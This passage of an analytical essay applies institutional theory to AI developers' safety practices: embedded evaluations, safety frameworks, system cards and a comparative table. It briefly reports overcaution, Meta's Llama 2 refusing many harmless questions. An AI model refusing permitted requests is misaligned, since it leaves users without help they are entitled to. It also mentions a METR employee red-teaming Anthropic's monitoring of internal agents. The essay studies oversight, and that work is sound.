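- Goodfire studies models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it hopes to help set them.

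That makes the early contracts important. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, and Apollo hopes others will adopt this design. But a company in a hurry may find it easier to copy OpenAI's restrictions than to negotiate from these principles. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed the accord, so their programs will help show which explanation is right. Similar terms would suggest a common cause if the companies hadn't seen the existing contracts, while reused distinctive clauses would suggest copying.

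### What decoupling would look like

An organization can also resemble its peers only on paper. John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced this idea, called decoupling, in 1977. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* explains that an organization under pressure may find that the expected practice would make its work less efficient, or that two expectations conflict. It then adopts the formal structure to satisfy outsiders but keeps working as before. This succeeds only while people trust that the organization does what it says, so Meyer and Rowan expected decoupled organizations to avoid or control inspection.

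A safety framework would be decoupled from practice if the company wrote it and then ignored it. Internal records might show that staff skipped a scheduled test, or used a model without the required safeguards after it had crossed a threshold. For a system card, the records might show that executives had set the release date before anyone ran the tests, and that no result could have changed it. A weak promise is not decoupling if the company keeps it, and a short card can accurately describe a small amount of testing.

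Anthropic is the easiest company to check because it has let outsiders see the most, and the evidence is mixed. By February 2026 its models had passed most of its tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and they had all agreed, about 17 percent of their colleagues could still have disagreed, because a sample of 16 would then be unanimous about 5 percent of the time (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). The survey was thin evidence, but Anthropic did make the assessment that its policy called for, so this is not a case of decoupling.

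Anthropic's later dispute with METR over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold is a closer example, but it could also have been an honest disagreement.

Anthropic's attitude to inspection is mixed as well. It let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking its systems for monitoring and securing internal agents, and the employee found several new weaknesses. A company with an empty policy would be unlikely to invite that. But when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions could protect a trade secret or hide a gap, so it helps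 that METR could freely share its main conclusions and say which redactions mattered.

OpenAI's terms raise a similar problem, because Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. According to NPR, OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". Decoupling usually depends on hiding the difference between the promise and the program, but OpenAI lets Apollo describe the limits of its access, so outsiders can see much of that difference.

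A gap between policy and practice can also close. Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to equal employment laws by changing first their formal structures and later their practices, though they had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. Anthropic published its policy in 2023 and activated its stronger safeguards in 2025, so someone who checked in 2024 might have wrongly concluded that the company would not follow through.

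### How the same pressures can drive companies apart

The sociologist Jens Beckert, in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010), objects that these pressures don't always produce similarity. He argues that power, the attraction of a model that seems to work, imitation under uncertainty, and competition can each make institutions more alike or more different. After the Second World War, for example, the United States used its power to impose democratic reforms on Germany and Japan. Colonial powers, however, had no wish for similarity and imposed institutions quite unlike those at home.

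Beckert takes most of his examples of divergence from states, but AI companies provide some too. California requires frameworks but doesn't say where the thresholds should be, so companies can obey the same law with different policies. Competition can also reward difference. While Meta's Llama 2 was refusing many harmless questions, Mistral released a model it described as intentionally unmoderated. Even a shared background can lead to different choices. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI but built a company with a different emphasis, including early investment in interpretability and later a constitution for Claude.

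Increasing returns can also preserve differences, as Beckert notes, citing Arthur and David. An organization that has invested in its own approach finds it hard to switch to someone else's. Partly for this reason, Ai2 kept its three training stages when other developers had moved to more complicated recipes.

Amodei is counting on competition to make AI companies more alike on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. This works if customers, employees or governments reward the safer company and its rivals respond. But competition could also lead one company to sell caution and another to sell freedom from restrictions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps, so Amodei doesn't seem to expect competition to be enough.

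If the same pressure can produce either result, finding that companies are alike doesn't confirm the theory. Its record in other fields is also hard to assess because researchers disagree about what should become similar and how to measure it. In one study of British public bodies, many complied with outside pressure, but far fewer converged on a common practice.

Direct applications of the theory to AI are weaker still. Johnson, in *The Responsible AI Cage*, argues that organizations publish AI principles and set up advisory boards largely to show that they belong to the responsible part of the field, and that funders' conditions can keep organizations from asking whether to use AI at all. The essay is a useful source of hypotheses, but it relies on anecdotes and does not count how many organizations changed their decisions. It is also more about organizations that adopt AI than the laboratories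 that build it. Finally, it treats similarity as unrelated to what works, which OpenAI's comparisons show would be a mistake for RLHF.

### The cases side by side

In this table, the cost of switching is what a developer would face if it dropped the practice today. The merit ratings are judgments about published evidence.

| Practice | Rival at adoption | Main route of spread | Evidence of merit | Cost of switching | Change by December 2026 |
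|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Supervised training on highly rated answers | Job moves, then papers, data and code | Strong | Low | Most of the original recipe gone, preference data kept |
| Refusal | Explaining the problem or giving a partial answer | Public data and safety tests | Better than no safeguard, worse than safe-completions | Moderate | OpenAI rewards safe partial help; others less clear |
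| Assistant persona | Autocomplete and other uses without a character | ChatGPT's success and chatbot text on the web | Weak | Low for details, unclear for the whole | Fuller characters, still assistants |
| Message format | A single block of text | Compatibility with OpenAI's interface | Good for compatibility, weak for security | High | New interfaces and roles, old labels kept |
| Model and system cards | IBM's FactSheets | Hugging Face's template, then law | Weak | Low, apart from legal duties | Focus moved from errors by group to severe risks |
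| Safety frameworks | Rough limits on acceptable risk | Pledges, METR's drafts, then law | Weak | Low, apart from legal duties | Anthropic's broad promise to pause gone |
| Safety training during pretraining | Post-training, already established | Research papers | Good in small models, mixed at scale | High for a full run | More use shortly before post-training |
| Unpenalized reasoning | Penalizing bad reasoning | Experiments and professional ties | Good but limited | Low | Public commitments, accidental breaches |
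| Embedded evaluators | Testing nearly finished models | Pledges, the accord and shared evaluators | Good argument, few results | Low | Programs at two companies, on different terms |

The evidence that a practice works is strongest when developers can test it against an alternative. OpenAI could test RLHF by training two models and asking people which one's answers they preferred. A company can't compare the next ten years with and without a safety framework, so it has more reason to rely on what its peers and regulators consider responsible. Institutional theory therefore explains the frameworks and cards better than it explains RLHF.

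Developers have usually changed the practices that were easy to change, but they have not always abandoned them. Companies can easily rewrite a model card or safety framework, and they have altered the contents a great deal, but they still publish these documents, at first because outsiders expected them and now because some laws require them. Arthur's model best fits the message format, which depends more than the other older defaults on what other companies do. Developers have extended that format without removing its basic labels.

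Of the practices AI developers share, the assistant persona is the hardest to explain. A company can change the character's manner with little effort, yet nearly all companies still sell a helpful assistant that talks like a person. This may be because customers prefer one. To find out, a company would have to offer a strong model without a persona to people who could just as easily choose an assistant, and no large developer has published such a test.
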